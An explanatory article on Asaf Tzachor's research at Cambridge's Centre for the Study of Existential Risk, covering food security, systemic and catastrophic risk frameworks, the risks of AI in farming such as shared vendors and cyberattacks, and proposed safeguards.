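# Asaf Tzachor's place in CSER's research on AI and systemic risk

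## Who is Asaf Tzachor, and what does CSER mean by systemic risk?

Asaf Tzachor is a sustainability researcher who studies food systems, natural resources and the risks of new technology. He led food security research at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and is now an associate professor at Reichman University in Israel. With CSER colleagues, he also wrote a 2020 paper on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in emergencies and a 2022 paper on its risks in farming.

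The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started CSER in 2012. Its main aim, according to its *About us* page, is to reduce the risk of human extinction or civilizational collapse, and its staff work on biological risks, environmental risks and AI. Food is not a separate item on that list, but in much of his work at CSER, Tzachor in effect argued for taking it as seriously as the others.

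### Tzachor's work on food

Before coming to Cambridge, Tzachor took a doctorate in engineering sciences at University College London, worked with clean-technology firms and then spent several years in the public sector, where he oversaw environmental science and technology programmes worth $500 million. By May 2021, when CSER interviewed him for *Meet the Researcher*, he was leading two projects.

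According to Tzachor's description on the website of Cambridge Global Food Security, another research group at the university, the project on food security and global catastrophic risks covered the shocks that might threaten the world's food supply, their consequences and ways to limit the damage. The project on AI for food supply chains focused on technology as a possible remedy. It led to Tzachor's *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Supply Chain Risk Management* (2020), a report in which scientists from CGIAR, a global partnership of agricultural research institutes, assessed priorities for AI in food chains and the constraints on using it. The report came out two years before the paper on the dangers of AI in farming.

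He later moved to Reichman University's School of Sustainability and served as its Acting Dean from 2023 to 2025. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy still lists him as lead of the food security project in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, but CSER now calls him a Research Affiliate and former Research Associate. Reichman University, in *Dr. Asaf Tzachor*, lists him as the school's current Vice Dean and says he continues to do research at CSER.

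Tzachor has worried about food since at least October 2019, when he wrote in *Down the Hunger Spiral*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, that agriculture, one of the hallmarks of civilization, might bring about civilization's demise. He explained his reasoning in the 2021 interview. To feed a growing population, people built a vast farming system around a handful of staples, such as wheat, maize and rice, which yield many calories and are fairly easy to grow and handle. Trade then made whole societies depend on those crops, the countries that export them and the routes used to ship them. The same expansion cleared forests, exhausted fisheries and added greenhouse gases, and this damage now undermines farming itself. Yet farming has to expand further, because more than 7.5 billion people need to eat. Tzachor called this a "progress trap".

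He expects technology to be part of the solution, and named intelligent machines in farming, bioengineering and climate engineering. But he said more unintended consequences will follow if people spread such tools "hastily, and irresponsibly". He sounded keener on growing algae, mealworms and mycoprotein (protein from fungi) in enclosed, modular units.

Tzachor did not estimate in the interview how likely a breakdown is. It is hard to dispute that the world relies on a few staple crops, but several more steps would have to follow before that reliance caused a global catastrophe. CSER researchers had already developed a way to set out such steps.

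### The 2018 classification

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event or process that does severe harm to people across the world. Authors differ on what counts as severe. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes scenarios that could kill a significant portion of humanity and leave the survivors more vulnerable to later threats. Later work from CSER uses the death of a tenth of the world's population as a rough benchmark.

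Systemic risk arises from the connections between parts of a system, which can turn a local failure into a general one. In a cascading failure, one part's failure causes others to fail, one after another. A single point of failure is a component on which many users depend, so its failure harms them all at once. A risk can be systemic without being catastrophic in CSER's sense, since a bank panic may ruin firms in twenty countries but kill almost nobody.

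The six authors of the 2018 paper included Shahar Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rees, but not Tzachor. Researchers had until then mostly traced a single path from one event, such as an asteroid impact, to mass death. Avin and colleagues broke every scenario into three components instead:

1. A critical system fails. This is any system whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The authors arrange these systems in levels, from the physical conditions for life, through cells, bodies and ecosystems, up to the food and health systems that people have built.
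2. The failure spreads worldwide. It can travel through natural processes such as winds and ocean currents, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or by means of things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and ideologies.
3. People fail to prevent or mitigate it. The failure may lie with individuals, in relations between them, in institutions, or beyond any one institution, as when states cannot cooperate.

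The authors consider a pandemic that begins with an accidental release from a laboratory. The critical systems it affects include anatomical ones (the human body). The pathogen copies itself, moves through air and water, and reaches new countries through airports and other transit hubs. Prevention fails at several levels at once: someone lacks skill or misjudges the danger, an institution has too few staff or the wrong incentives, and nobody above it monitors the work or enforces the rules. If the pandemic had instead started because of underinvestment in veterinary surveillance, it would affect the same bodies and spread by the same routes. Only the failure of prevention would be different, and a government would need a different policy to avert it.

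The discussion of food is one of the most useful parts of the paper. The paper argues that a regional crop failure falls far short of a global catastrophe unless something spreads it. But an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war could block out sunlight and lead to mass starvation, so other ways of producing food would help after any of them. Someone who studied only one of these hazards would probably undervalue that remedy.

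The classification sorts risks but does not measure them. The authors placed eight hypothetical scenarios in a grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms. They left out failures of prevention because including them would have split each scenario too finely. They also warned that a remedy with many uses does not automatically deserve priority, since probability, effectiveness and cost matter too. The scheme has provided a framework for much of CSER's research, according to the headnote to the 2024 reprint of Avin, Wintle and colleagues' *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*.

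### Volcanoes and climate

CSER now has a line of research called Global Systemic Risk. In its outline of the work, CSER explains that researchers usually study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately, but that these drivers interact, small local shocks can cascade, and slow stresses can erode the world's resilience. CSER staff work with United Nations bodies and the G20 on such risks. CSER lists several early contributions to the field, including an analysis of infrastructure "pinch points" in volcanic risk and a mapping of the pathways from climate change to global catastrophe. These descriptions fit two 2021 papers that Tzachor co-wrote, neither of which is about AI.

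In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) argued that eruptions of grades 3 to 6 on the volcanic explosivity index can now also do worldwide harm, because shipping lanes, submarine cables and air routes cluster near active volcanoes. Work on global catastrophe had concentrated on grades 7 and 8. Their main evidence is a comparison of two eruptions. Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, a grade 4, closed European airspace in 2010 and cost the world economy about $5 billion. Pinatubo in the Philippines, a grade 6 and about a hundred times larger, cost about $740 million in 2021 dollars when it erupted in 1991.

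The authors then named seven pinch points. One is northern Taiwan, where ash from the Tatun volcanoes could cut off the port and the electricity that the chipmaker TSMC relies on. TSMC produces over 90% of the most advanced chips, which makes it a clear single point of failure for the world economy. Another is the Luzon Strait, which has at least 17 submarine cables. In 2006, an earthquake set off underwater landslides that severed nine cables there, and 11 ships needed 49 days to repair them. The authors also cite modelling that estimates a grade 6 eruption of Mount Rainier, near Seattle, could cause up to $7.63 trillion in lost output over five years.

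The mechanism is convincing, and the 2006 cable break shows it at work, although an earthquake caused that break, not a volcano. It is much less clear whether the mechanism could cause a global catastrophe. The paper is a short comment whose authors picked the seven places by their own judgement of how critical each one is, and gave no probabilities. They count the harm mostly in money and delay, which falls far short of the death of a tenth of humanity. The paper barely mentions food, except for the crop failures that followed the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which was a grade 7. Both the paper and Tzachor's work on food deal with bottlenecks, such as the few crowded straits that carry much of the world's trade and the few crops that supply much of its diet.

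Food is central to *Assessing climate change's contribution to global catastrophic risk*, by SJ Beard, Lauren Holt, Tzachor, Luke Kemp, Avin, Phil Torres and Haydn Belfield. When they began, nobody had yet described a clear and credible mechanism by which a changing climate could cause a global catastrophe. They combined existing tools into a three-stage procedure, without running a climate model of their own. An analyst first asks how far humanity has pushed the planet out of the stable conditions in which civilization grew up, then uses the 2018 classification and related schemes to trace which critical systems might fail and how the failure would spread, and finally asks why governments might not stop it.

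They illustrated the procedure with what they call a "global systems death spiral". The loss of species and ecosystems harms farming, for instance through poorer soils and fewer pollinating insects. Food shortages make conflict and state failure more likely. If that disorder causes further environmental damage, the cycle reinforces itself.

In this account, climate change alters growing conditions through heat and rainfall, extends the range of pests and diseases, and disrupts harvests, storage and transport through extreme weather. Its boldest claim is that any one of these effects could set off a scenario in which the world's food system can no longer provide minimum nutrition. The authors base this claim on their "initial research", citing Tzachor's own works from 2019 and 2020.

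Some readers of the preprint objected that crop yields have risen much faster than warming has reduced them, so future hunger is more likely to come from poverty and unequal access than from a worldwide shortage. The paper acknowledges that food production has increased dramatically. One author replied that by "catastrophe" they mean the shock together with its cascade through connected systems, and that they are concerned with how vulnerable the food supply is to sudden disruption. That is a fair answer, but it depends entirely on the cascade, which the paper sketches but does not test.

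The climate paper is therefore the one that describes food as a critical system in the sense of the 2018 classification. Tzachor's concern already appears in the 2019 post, so it did not come from either paper. The classification gave him and his co-authors a way to connect a failure of the food supply with failures elsewhere.

### Tzachor's co-authors

Two colleagues have each co-written more than one of Tzachor's papers on AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2020 paper on emergencies and the 2022 paper on farming. Avin co-wrote the climate paper, the farming paper and a 2023 paper on AI in water systems.

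| Paper | Tzachor | Ó hÉigeartaigh | Avin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of risks, 2018, by Avin and colleagues | no | yes | yes |
| AI in emergencies, 2020 | yes | yes | no |
| Climate change and catastrophic risk, 2021 | yes | no | yes |
| Volcanic pinch points, 2021, by Mani and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| AI in farming, 2022 | yes | yes | yes |
| AI in water systems, 2023 | yes | no | yes |

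The farming paper is the only one of the six that all three men wrote together. Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh have long worked together on AI outside these papers, and CSER's *Shahar Avin* lists much of that work, including a well-known report on malicious uses of AI. They probably brought the knowledge of AI risk to the farming paper and Tzachor the knowledge of food systems, though a list of authors doesn't show who contributed which idea.

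Avin is now an Assistant Research Professor at CSER, according to *Shahar Avin*, from the Institute for Technology and Humanity, CSER's parent body at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh, formerly CSER's Executive Director, directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme CSER shares with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge. CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* also lists him as a CSER Research Affiliate. In 2026 he joined the panel of 60 experts advising the European Union on carrying out its AI Act, according to a news item from the Cambridge School of Arts and Humanities.

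### Systemic risk in the 2025 paper

CSER researchers gave a fuller account of systemic risk in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025). The paper aims to join two bodies of research that had developed mostly separately, one on worst-case outcomes and one on how risk emerges in a connected world. Its twelve authors include Ó hÉigeartaigh, as well as Mani and Kemp from the volcano and climate papers, but not Tzachor or Avin.

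They criticize earlier writers for often equating risk with hazard, and so producing lists of hazards such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. They distinguish four contributions to the risk of catastrophe. Hazards are the events or processes that start the damage. Vulnerability is the property of a system that determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard produces. Amplification is the process by which the damage grows beyond the direct impact. Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change, as when survivors of a collapse find that earlier generations have used up the easily reached fossil fuels.

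The authors borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall to explain how connection can both protect people and put them at risk. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, trade lets one region cover another's bad harvest, but it also lets a large enough failure spread to everyone. The authors say that growing connection, a loss of diversity and a growing reliance on advanced technology all make the world more vulnerable.

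The paper covers both food and AI, each as one example among several. It uses food to illustrate the loss of diversity. Production increasingly depends on a few staple grains, a few companies and a few countries, which raises output in ordinary times but leaves people exposed when conditions suddenly change. Tzachor said something very similar in the 2021 interview, but the paper cites other researchers for this point, so the similarity isn't evidence that the point came from him. The paper treats AI mainly as a hazard driven by economic and geopolitical competition that could do catastrophic harm by destabilising societies or by adding to biological and nuclear dangers.

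The paper's references show Tzachor's influence. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite the volcano paper to show how clustered infrastructure amplifies a hazard, the climate paper for indirect harms such as famine and conflict, and his 2021 paper on future foods as an example of dividing a critical system into separate modules. They cite the 2022 farming paper once, for the claim that more AI in agriculture will deepen humanity's dependence on technology. They do not explain how a fault in farm software would spread between farms, or how much food the world might lose if it did.

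## How could AI on farms cause failures that spread?

Tzachor took up this question in the 2022 farming paper, which he wrote for the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two CGIAR researchers, Medha Devare and Brian King. It is a Perspective, an article in which authors argue for a view using existing literature and examples. Tzachor and his co-authors ran no experiment and did not estimate how likely any failure is or how much food the world would lose.

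Tzachor and his co-authors begin with the history of farm technology. New crop varieties and chemicals have raised yields for more than a century, but intensive farming has also eroded soil and polluted water, and a preference for a few plant varieties has eliminated over 75% of the world's crop genetic diversity. They blame people's failure to anticipate the effects of technology rather than the technology itself. They think AI could repeat the pattern through poor data, narrow goals, unequal access, and deployment on so many farms that one fault harms them all.

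### Poor data, narrow goals and unequal access

AI on farms is mostly machine learning, in which a model finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict or recommend. Agricultural institutes hold plenty of data, but it is often in incompatible formats, and outsiders can't find, interpret or reuse it. Coverage is also uneven, because researchers spent decades on wheat, rice and maize and much less time on cassava, sorghum and quinoa, which matter most to the poorest growers. Typical datasets also contain little about Indigenous practices and mixed systems, such as grazing animals among trees.

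The authors worry that models will perform badly for smallholders as a result. Farmers would then stop trusting digital extension services (technical advice delivered by phone or computer), and food security would eventually suffer. Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021) described a closely related problem in *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*. A model that works well on a big farm with plenty of data may give damaging advice on a small farm elsewhere.

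Good data would not help if the model had the wrong goal. Earlier technologies that farmers used to maximize yield also brought new pests, pollution and a loss of biodiversity, and a model that scores its recommendations only by yield could do the same. The authors also apply this reasoning to labour. More than 98 million children work in farming, fishing, forestry and livestock, and software that takes no account of who does the work may help keep them in that work.

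The other concern is access. Small-scale farmers run 475 million of the world's roughly 570 million farms, and many of them have poor internet connections or none. The authors expect large commercial farms to benefit first. Smallholders may fall further behind, or come to depend on proprietary systems they do not fully understand. The concern persists in *AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026), which lists unequal access to information and threats to farmers' control of their data among the main dangers of AI in food production.

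Most of these harms, though serious, are not systemic in CSER's sense, because they do not start as local failures and then spread. Bad advice about cassava hurts the farmers who follow it, and exclusion widens inequality even if every machine works. The paper uses "systemic" more loosely than CSER's work on catastrophe does. Its argument that failures could spread depends almost entirely on many farms using the same technology.

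### Four ways for a failure to spread

The authors describe four routes, though they overlap.

The authors expect commercial farms to rely on a small number of machine-learning platforms as AI becomes indispensable to them. Large areas of cropland and pasture would then depend on the same software. The authors call these platforms "centralized points of failure" because an attack on one could do damage disproportionate to the effort.

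Criminals could launch cyberattacks on farms using ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, or denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops responding. They could also interfere with self-driving tractors, crop-inspection robots and automatic sprayers. The University of Cambridge press release on the paper also mentions data poisoning, in which attackers add false entries to a dataset so that a model learns the wrong thing.

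The paper cites two cyberattacks from 2021. One hit the Australian and North American works of JBS, the world's largest meat processor. The other hit NEW Cooperative, which provides feed grain for 11 million farm animals in the United States, and the attackers demanded a ransom of $5.9 million. The paper presents both as warnings about digital technology in the food chain, not as examples of attacks on AI.

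**A shared error** could cause widespread failure without an attacker. Many farms might grow a single genotype of one crop over huge areas and use the same suite of algorithms to water, fertilize and inspect it. An error in the model, or badly calibrated sensors, could then put too much fertilizer on every field. That would damage soil microbes, and the authors say crops could fail on a large scale. The uniformity of the plants increases the damage because no field differs enough from the others to escape.

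The first half of this scenario is easy to believe. Galaz and colleagues noted that many farmers already use precision equipment to put more nitrogen on the poorest parts of rain-fed fields, hoping to raise yields there. The second half has less support, because Tzachor and his co-authors cite no case in which over-fertilizing led to crop failure on that scale and do not work out how large the overdose would have to be. Farmers also pay for fertilizer and would probably notice if they were suddenly using far more of it. A small excess is more worrying in this respect, since it could harm the soil for years before anyone traced the cause.

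Automated systems can react to one another so quickly that a failure spreads before people have time to step in. The standard example is a "flash crash" in a stock market, where trading programs respond to each other's sales and prices collapse within minutes. The authors think the risk of something similar may grow as digital tools enter every part of farming and food supply. They do not describe such a crash on a farm, and one is hard to imagine, because crops grow over months and most mistakes in a field take days to do harm. A crash seems more likely in the buying and delivery of food, where one company's software might respond to a price rise that another company's software had caused.

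### Cyberattacks on food companies since 2022

Attackers have continued to hit food companies, and a 2025 case shows how an attack on one firm can disrupt others. United Natural Foods, a North American wholesaler, supplies 30,000 grocery stores. After it was attacked in June, it shut down its entire network and paused deliveries to Whole Foods, and some of that chain's stores had empty shelves, CyberScoop reported. The company estimated its lost sales at up to $400 million. By mid-July its operations were back to normal, and its chief executive expected no lasting effect on them, according to Distribution Strategy's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). There is no public evidence that AI played any part in the attack.

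A series of attacks in autumn 2026 is closer to what Tzachor and his co-authors had in mind, because it went through equipment that many companies shared. In October, attackers took control of refrigeration systems at about 700 French supermarkets (Kovacs 2026, *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers*). Three weeks later, shops in Belgium, Luxembourg, Sweden and several other countries had the same problem. The attackers remotely switched the units to defrost mode, so the fridges warmed up and the food spoiled (Zorz 2026, *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*).

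Delhaize, Carrefour and Spar are competitors, but all three lost food in Belgium on the same night. The controllers in the French attacks came from only three brands, Danfoss, Copeland and Dixell. Many of the units exposed to the internet were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. In Sweden, however, the attack on the Ica chain affected only a small number of stores, which had their own connections outside the company's central network. Using the same controller exposed the chains to the attack, but the well-protected network that most of Ica's shops shared seems to have saved them.

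There is no sign that AI caused any of this. British officials blamed known vulnerabilities and default passwords, according to ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). In a separate experiment after the French attacks, the security firm Finite State used AI to examine the software of one Danfoss controller, and within hours it rediscovered two of three known flaws. Security Buzz's *AI Finds Refrigeration Flaws in Hours as Known Vulnerabilities Leave Supermarkets Exposed* (2026) found no evidence that the attackers had used those flaws. Nobody had identified the attackers by early November, so they may have had help from AI.

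The attacks hit shops rather than farms, and the losses of tons of food and millions of dollars were far from a food shortage. But the attacks show that a weakness in a few manufacturers' products can harm competing companies in several countries at once.

### Libraries, vendors and shared models

The 2022 paper's examples of a shared platform, TensorFlow and PyTorch, are poor ones. Both are software libraries, collections of ready-made code that programmers use to build and train models. Farmers rarely deal with either. Two companies can build on PyTorch, train their models on data from different fields and sell products that give opposite advice about the same crop. If one company's model is wrong, only that company's customers suffer.

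A software library carries some shared risk, since a security hole in it could end up in every product that includes it. But companies run different versions and update them at different times, and a model already running on a tractor doesn't stop if the library's website goes down. Farms that use the same library may still have different models, services and suppliers.

The case that failures could spread is stronger when farms share a vendor. A vendor may sell one model to thousands of farms and send them all the same update, so a mistake in the update would produce the same wrong dose on every farm. The over-fertilizing scenario in the 2022 paper works this way because it assumes one suite of algorithms runs all the fields. Seth Baum, a co-author of the Galaz study, summarized it in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*.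 He also traces the danger to companies, writing that a small disturbance can spread widely when a few AI firms do most of the environmental analysis.

Cloud services could also spread failures between farms. Galaz and colleagues pointed out that farms rarely have enough computing power to store and analyse their own data, so they usually send it elsewhere. If a large cloud provider failed, farms using rival vendors could lose service at the same time. An outage would leave farmers without advice rather than give them bad advice, and most could wait a day or rely on their own judgement. It would be more serious if an automatic irrigation system stopped during a heatwave.

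Failures could also spread through foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models, including large language models (LLMs), on which many companies now build their products. If several farm-advice services use the same model, its errors could appear in all of them, even though the services look independent to the farmer. How often that would happen depends on what each company adds, such as local soil data or checks by an agronomist. This route may become the most important as more farmers take advice from chatbots, but for now the argument for it rests on reasoning. The paper's claim is currently strongest for the vendor route, at least for deliberate attacks, because the supermarket attacks are evidence for it.

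### Ten regions and one fault

Sharing software matters even when the shared software is no worse than the alternatives. Suppose that each of ten farming regions has a 1% chance every year of losing its crop because of bad software. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, whether each region has its own system or all ten use the same one, but with a shared system the failures are more likely to happen in the same year.

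| | Ten separate systems | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of regional failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one region fails | about 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail together | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

If ten regions each have a 1% chance of failure and use separate systems that fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. If the failures come from a shared fault, the chance is 1%, because either all ten regions fail or none do.

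The shared system would look safer most of the time. Some region would fail in about one year in ten under separate systems, but in only one year in a hundred under the shared one, so people could use it for decades and see nothing wrong. When one region loses its crop, the other nine can send it food, but a failure of the shared system would leave all ten without a crop and unable to help each other.

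Real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. The figure of 10⁻²⁰ requires complete independence, but real software systems often share some code, data or suppliers. If even a tenth of each region's risk came from a shared component, the chance of losing all ten crops in the same year would be about 0.1%, which is 10¹⁷ times higher than under full independence.

On the other hand, ten regions that pool their money might build a much better system. If this cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.01%, the expected number of regional failures per year would fall to 0.001, and all ten regions would fail together about once in ten thousand years. Whether sharing a system is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose ten crops at once than one at a time. For food, it is probably much worse, because people can't wait until next year to eat.

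### From crop failure to global catastrophe

Even ten failed regions would not necessarily amount to a global catastrophe. The 2018 classification offers a way to see what else would have to go wrong. The farming paper does not apply it, so the following is only an illustration, based on the over-fertilizing scenario:

- **Critical system:** the food supply, along with the soil ecosystems that support it.
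- **Spread:** the internet, over which a vendor sends the same faulty update to farms in many countries.
- **Failure of prevention:** an engineer overlooks the error, the company has tested the model on too few soils, and no authority keeps track of how many farms depend on one product.

To become a global catastrophe, the fault would have to reach a large share of the world's staple crops, do its damage before farmers switched the system off, and cause losses too big for food stocks and unaffected regions to cover. In the farming paper, Tzachor and his co-authors do not argue that all this would happen. The worst outcome they describe in the over-fertilizing scenario is large-scale crop failure.

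The unequal access to AI that worries them is also a reason to doubt that a failure would be worldwide. If most of the 475 million small farms remain without AI, a software fault cannot affect them directly. This protects the food supply only partly, because the number of farms is a poor guide to how much food they grow. A failure on large farms in a few exporting countries could still raise prices for everyone who buys grain.

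None of the farming paper's 40 references is to CSER's work on systemic or catastrophic risk, although Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh knew that work and had both co-written the 2018 classification. The paper's ideas are compatible with CSER's, and both include single points of failure and cascades. But the paper draws its evidence from agricultural research, social science and studies of how machines behave, and it does not link farm AI to global catastrophe.

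### Earlier work on the same risks

In the press release, Tzachor said that "no-one seems to have asked" whether the rapid deployment of AI in farming carried any risks, which was wrong if taken literally. His own paper supports its point about farmers' work, identity and ownership rights with a 2019 review by Klerkx, Jakku and Labarthe of social science on digital farming. It also cites a 2017 review by Wolfert and colleagues for the danger that smallholders get locked into proprietary systems, and a 2020 conference paper by Sontowski and colleagues about cyberattacks on smart farms.

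The study by Galaz and colleagues came closer still. They used a definition of systemic risk close to CSER's and applied the idea of a "normal accident", in which a complex system breaks down even though people manage each of its parts properly. Their example was a regional network of connected farms, where a failure might spread to the region's food supply chain. They also covered biased data, unequal access, cyberattacks and the loss of resilience that can follow when farmers pursue efficiency in a few crops. These risks overlap heavily with those in the 2022 paper.

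Galaz and colleagues also collected some data, which Tzachor and his co-authors did not. They identified 339 companies developing AI and related technology for farming, forestry and aquaculture, and found that only 14% had public policies on how they managed data. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, investment in such technology came to $8.5 billion between 2007 and 2020, most of it in agriculture. These figures give some indication of how fast the technology was spreading, but not of how often it failed. Galaz and colleagues admitted that many of the risks they discussed were tentative and hard to quantify.

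The journal version of their study, *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, came out on 17 September 2021, five months before the farming paper. The farming paper does not cite it, although King is an author of both. Timing may be part of the reason, because Tzachor and his co-authors submitted their manuscript four weeks before the journal version appeared, but they had until January to revise it.

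A milder form of Tzachor's remark is easier to defend. By early 2022, a few researchers had asked about the risks of AI on farms, but most people writing rules for AI had not. Galaz and colleagues examined 186 sets of principles for responsible AI and found that they consistently neglected climate and the environment, or gave them far less attention than transparency and bias. Like Tzachor, Galaz and colleagues thought that others had overlooked or barely explored the unexpected social and ecological effects of these technologies.

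## What safeguards did Tzachor and co-authors propose for farming and for emergencies?

Tzachor had proposed safeguards for using AI in an emergency, when there was no time for a long review, twenty months before the farming paper. In June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Tzachor, Whittlestone, Lalitha Sundaram and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2020) published *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*, a two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They argued that the rush to use AI did not justify neglecting ethics, and that people had to find ways to do ethics just as fast.

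### Ethics with urgency

The authors saw the pandemic as an unprecedented opportunity to use AI for good, but thought that scaling it up in a hurry was risky. For example, CSER reported in a news item about two other papers that the US prison system reused a racially biased tool for estimating which prisoners would reoffend to manage the risk of COVID-19 infection.

Ethics with urgency has at least three elements, according to CSER's *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020). A contact-tracing app, which warns people that they have been near someone infected, can illustrate them:

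1. Rapid foresight, to anticipate risks. Reviewers might ask whether the app really needs to store everyone's location indefinitely.
2. Checks that the system behaves as intended. Engineers might find that the app misses real contacts, or that it warns people who were on the other side of a wall.
3. Ongoing, independent oversight. Someone outside the company and the health ministry would watch for new uses of the data, for instance by the police.

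The authors suggested that these steps could bring the benefits of AI sooner, because the public would trust it more. That is plausible for an app people choose to install, but less so for the prison tool, since prisoners have no say in whether the authorities use it. Oversight might protect them, but it would probably take extra time.

The main difficulty is that a fast review may be shallow. Jess Whittlestone, then at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, spoke for the proposal in public, and she in effect suggested doing much of the work before the crisis. In an MIT Technology Review interview, *If AI is going to help us in a crisis* (Heaven, 2020), she said AI will be quicker to deploy if developers build ethics in from the start, which she called "ethics by design". She also wanted people with technical expertise at every level of AI's development and use.

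This works best when someone has foreseen how people will use the tool in a crisis. The developers of a tool for predicting reoffending had no reason to check whether it could also predict infections. But if the prison authorities had already held a record of the tool's bias, a reviewer could have questioned the new use within hours.

Research on AI in emergencies still seems limited. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, a literature review, found relatively few papers on the subject, although there are many on the ethics of AI in healthcare generally. *The humanitarian AI paradox* warns that the use of AI for mental health care in humanitarian crises is already growing faster than the systems needed to guide it safely.

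### Who controls the data?

The 2022 farming paper deals with problems that develop more slowly than emergencies, so Tzachor and his co-authors could propose remedies that take longer. They first want agricultural data to be "FAIR" (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable). This means that researchers put datasets in known repositories and use the same formats and vocabulary, so that a model can combine soil records from one institute with harvest records from another. CGIAR has adopted the principles and made its data easier to find, but when the paper came out, it was still struggling to make the datasets work together.

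The authors think a company that profits from a model trained on farmers' open data should pay the farmers, which would also encourage them to share more and better-organized data. But a high price could shut out projects that make no money, such as a free advice service for poor farmers. To avoid this, the authors suggest that a licence could treat commercial and non-commercial users differently, or that farmers could share data only within groups whose members all stand to benefit.

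They proposed letting farmers make such choices through data cooperatives, farmer-owned bodies that store farmers' data and decide who may use it. One American example, the Ag Data Coalition, gives each farmer secure data storage and lets the farmer choose which agencies or researchers may see the data. Another, the Grower Information Services Cooperative, pools its members' data and analyses it for them. The paper also mentions FarmStack, a data-sharing system that the non-profit Digital Green was developing for farmers in India.

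Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) have since piloted a shared data platform based on FarmStack. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, they describe five groups that built farm chatbots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A lack of common standards, a lack of resources for preparing the data, and some partners' worries about their own position often hindered sharing. Collis and colleagues hoped the platform would reduce the effort of sharing, but they expect the partners' worries to be harder to overcome. The pilot was for organizations that build chatbots, so it provides little evidence about whether farmers would join a cooperative or get a fair price.

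Better data would reduce the risk of bad advice for smallholders, and cooperatives would make it harder for a company to lock farmers into its own system. Neither would do much to stop a failure from spreading, and shared data could even create a new single point of failure. Collis and colleagues recommend a common body of farming information that every advice service could use. That would save a lot of duplicated work, and more people would check each entry, but a wrong pesticide dose that they missed could reach the users of every service.

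### Responsible research and innovation

The authors then adapt responsible research and innovation, an approach in which developers are expected to anticipate effects, examine their assumptions, include those affected and respond to what they learn. They list 16 measures under these four headings, and the table gives one from each.

| Part | Example of a measure | Risk it would reduce |
|---|---|---|
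| Anticipation | CGIAR centres and UN agencies work through scenarios of long-term harm | Soil damage caused by software that pursues only yield |
| Reflexivity | AI laboratories take on rural anthropologists and ethicists | Models that overlook Indigenous and mixed farming |
| Inclusion | Organizers pay randomly chosen smallholders, including some without internet access, to discuss a planned service in small groups | Tools that don't suit the poorest farmers |
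| Responsiveness | Governments assess the social and environmental impact of new models | Software that takes no account of child labour |

The measures for inclusion are the most practical of these, since a developer could learn a lot from talking with farmers for a few days. A farmer can say straight away that a recommended herbicide costs too much. But the discussions would achieve little if the developer could ignore them, and the authors don't explain who would make it act on what farmers say. They also don't rank the 16 measures or estimate their cost, which matters to a small agriculture ministry that can afford only two or three.

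A more serious gap is that none of the measures directly limits how many farms may rely on one vendor, or requires a backup. A regulator could carry out the whole list and still have most of a country's wheat under one company's software. That software would probably be better and safer, but the farms would still fail together if it failed.

### Digital sandboxes

Of the proposals, the digital sandbox comes closest to dealing with large-scale failure. It is a supervised test site, part physical and part simulated, where developers try out farm AI before releasing it widely. The authors compare it to the biosafety rules that govern research on genetically modified organisms. Friendly hackers would attack the machines to find weaknesses. Operators would publish anonymized reports of failures so that other developers could learn from them. Governments could set aside public farmland for the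 tests and temporarily waive rules that would otherwise prevent them. After testing, developers would release the system in stages.

The paper gives two existing examples. At Harper Adams University's Hands Free Hectare in England, researchers test autonomous machines on a real field. The AI Lab at Makerere University in Uganda uses machine learning to predict the spread of plant diseases. The English project is the better example, because the paper describes how the Ugandan lab uses AI but not how it tests a product under supervision.

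A sandbox is good at catching a faulty machine but worse at catching faults that appear only in unusual conditions. If a sprayer misreads its sensors and applies twice the right dose, someone will probably notice during the first week. But suppose a model gives bad watering advice only in a severe drought, which comes on average one year in ten. There is a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance that a two-year trial includes no drought, in which case the model passes. When the drought does come, every farm in the region that uses the model gets the bad advice in the same year. The simulated part of the sandbox could reveal the fault sooner, but only if somebody thought to simulate a drought.

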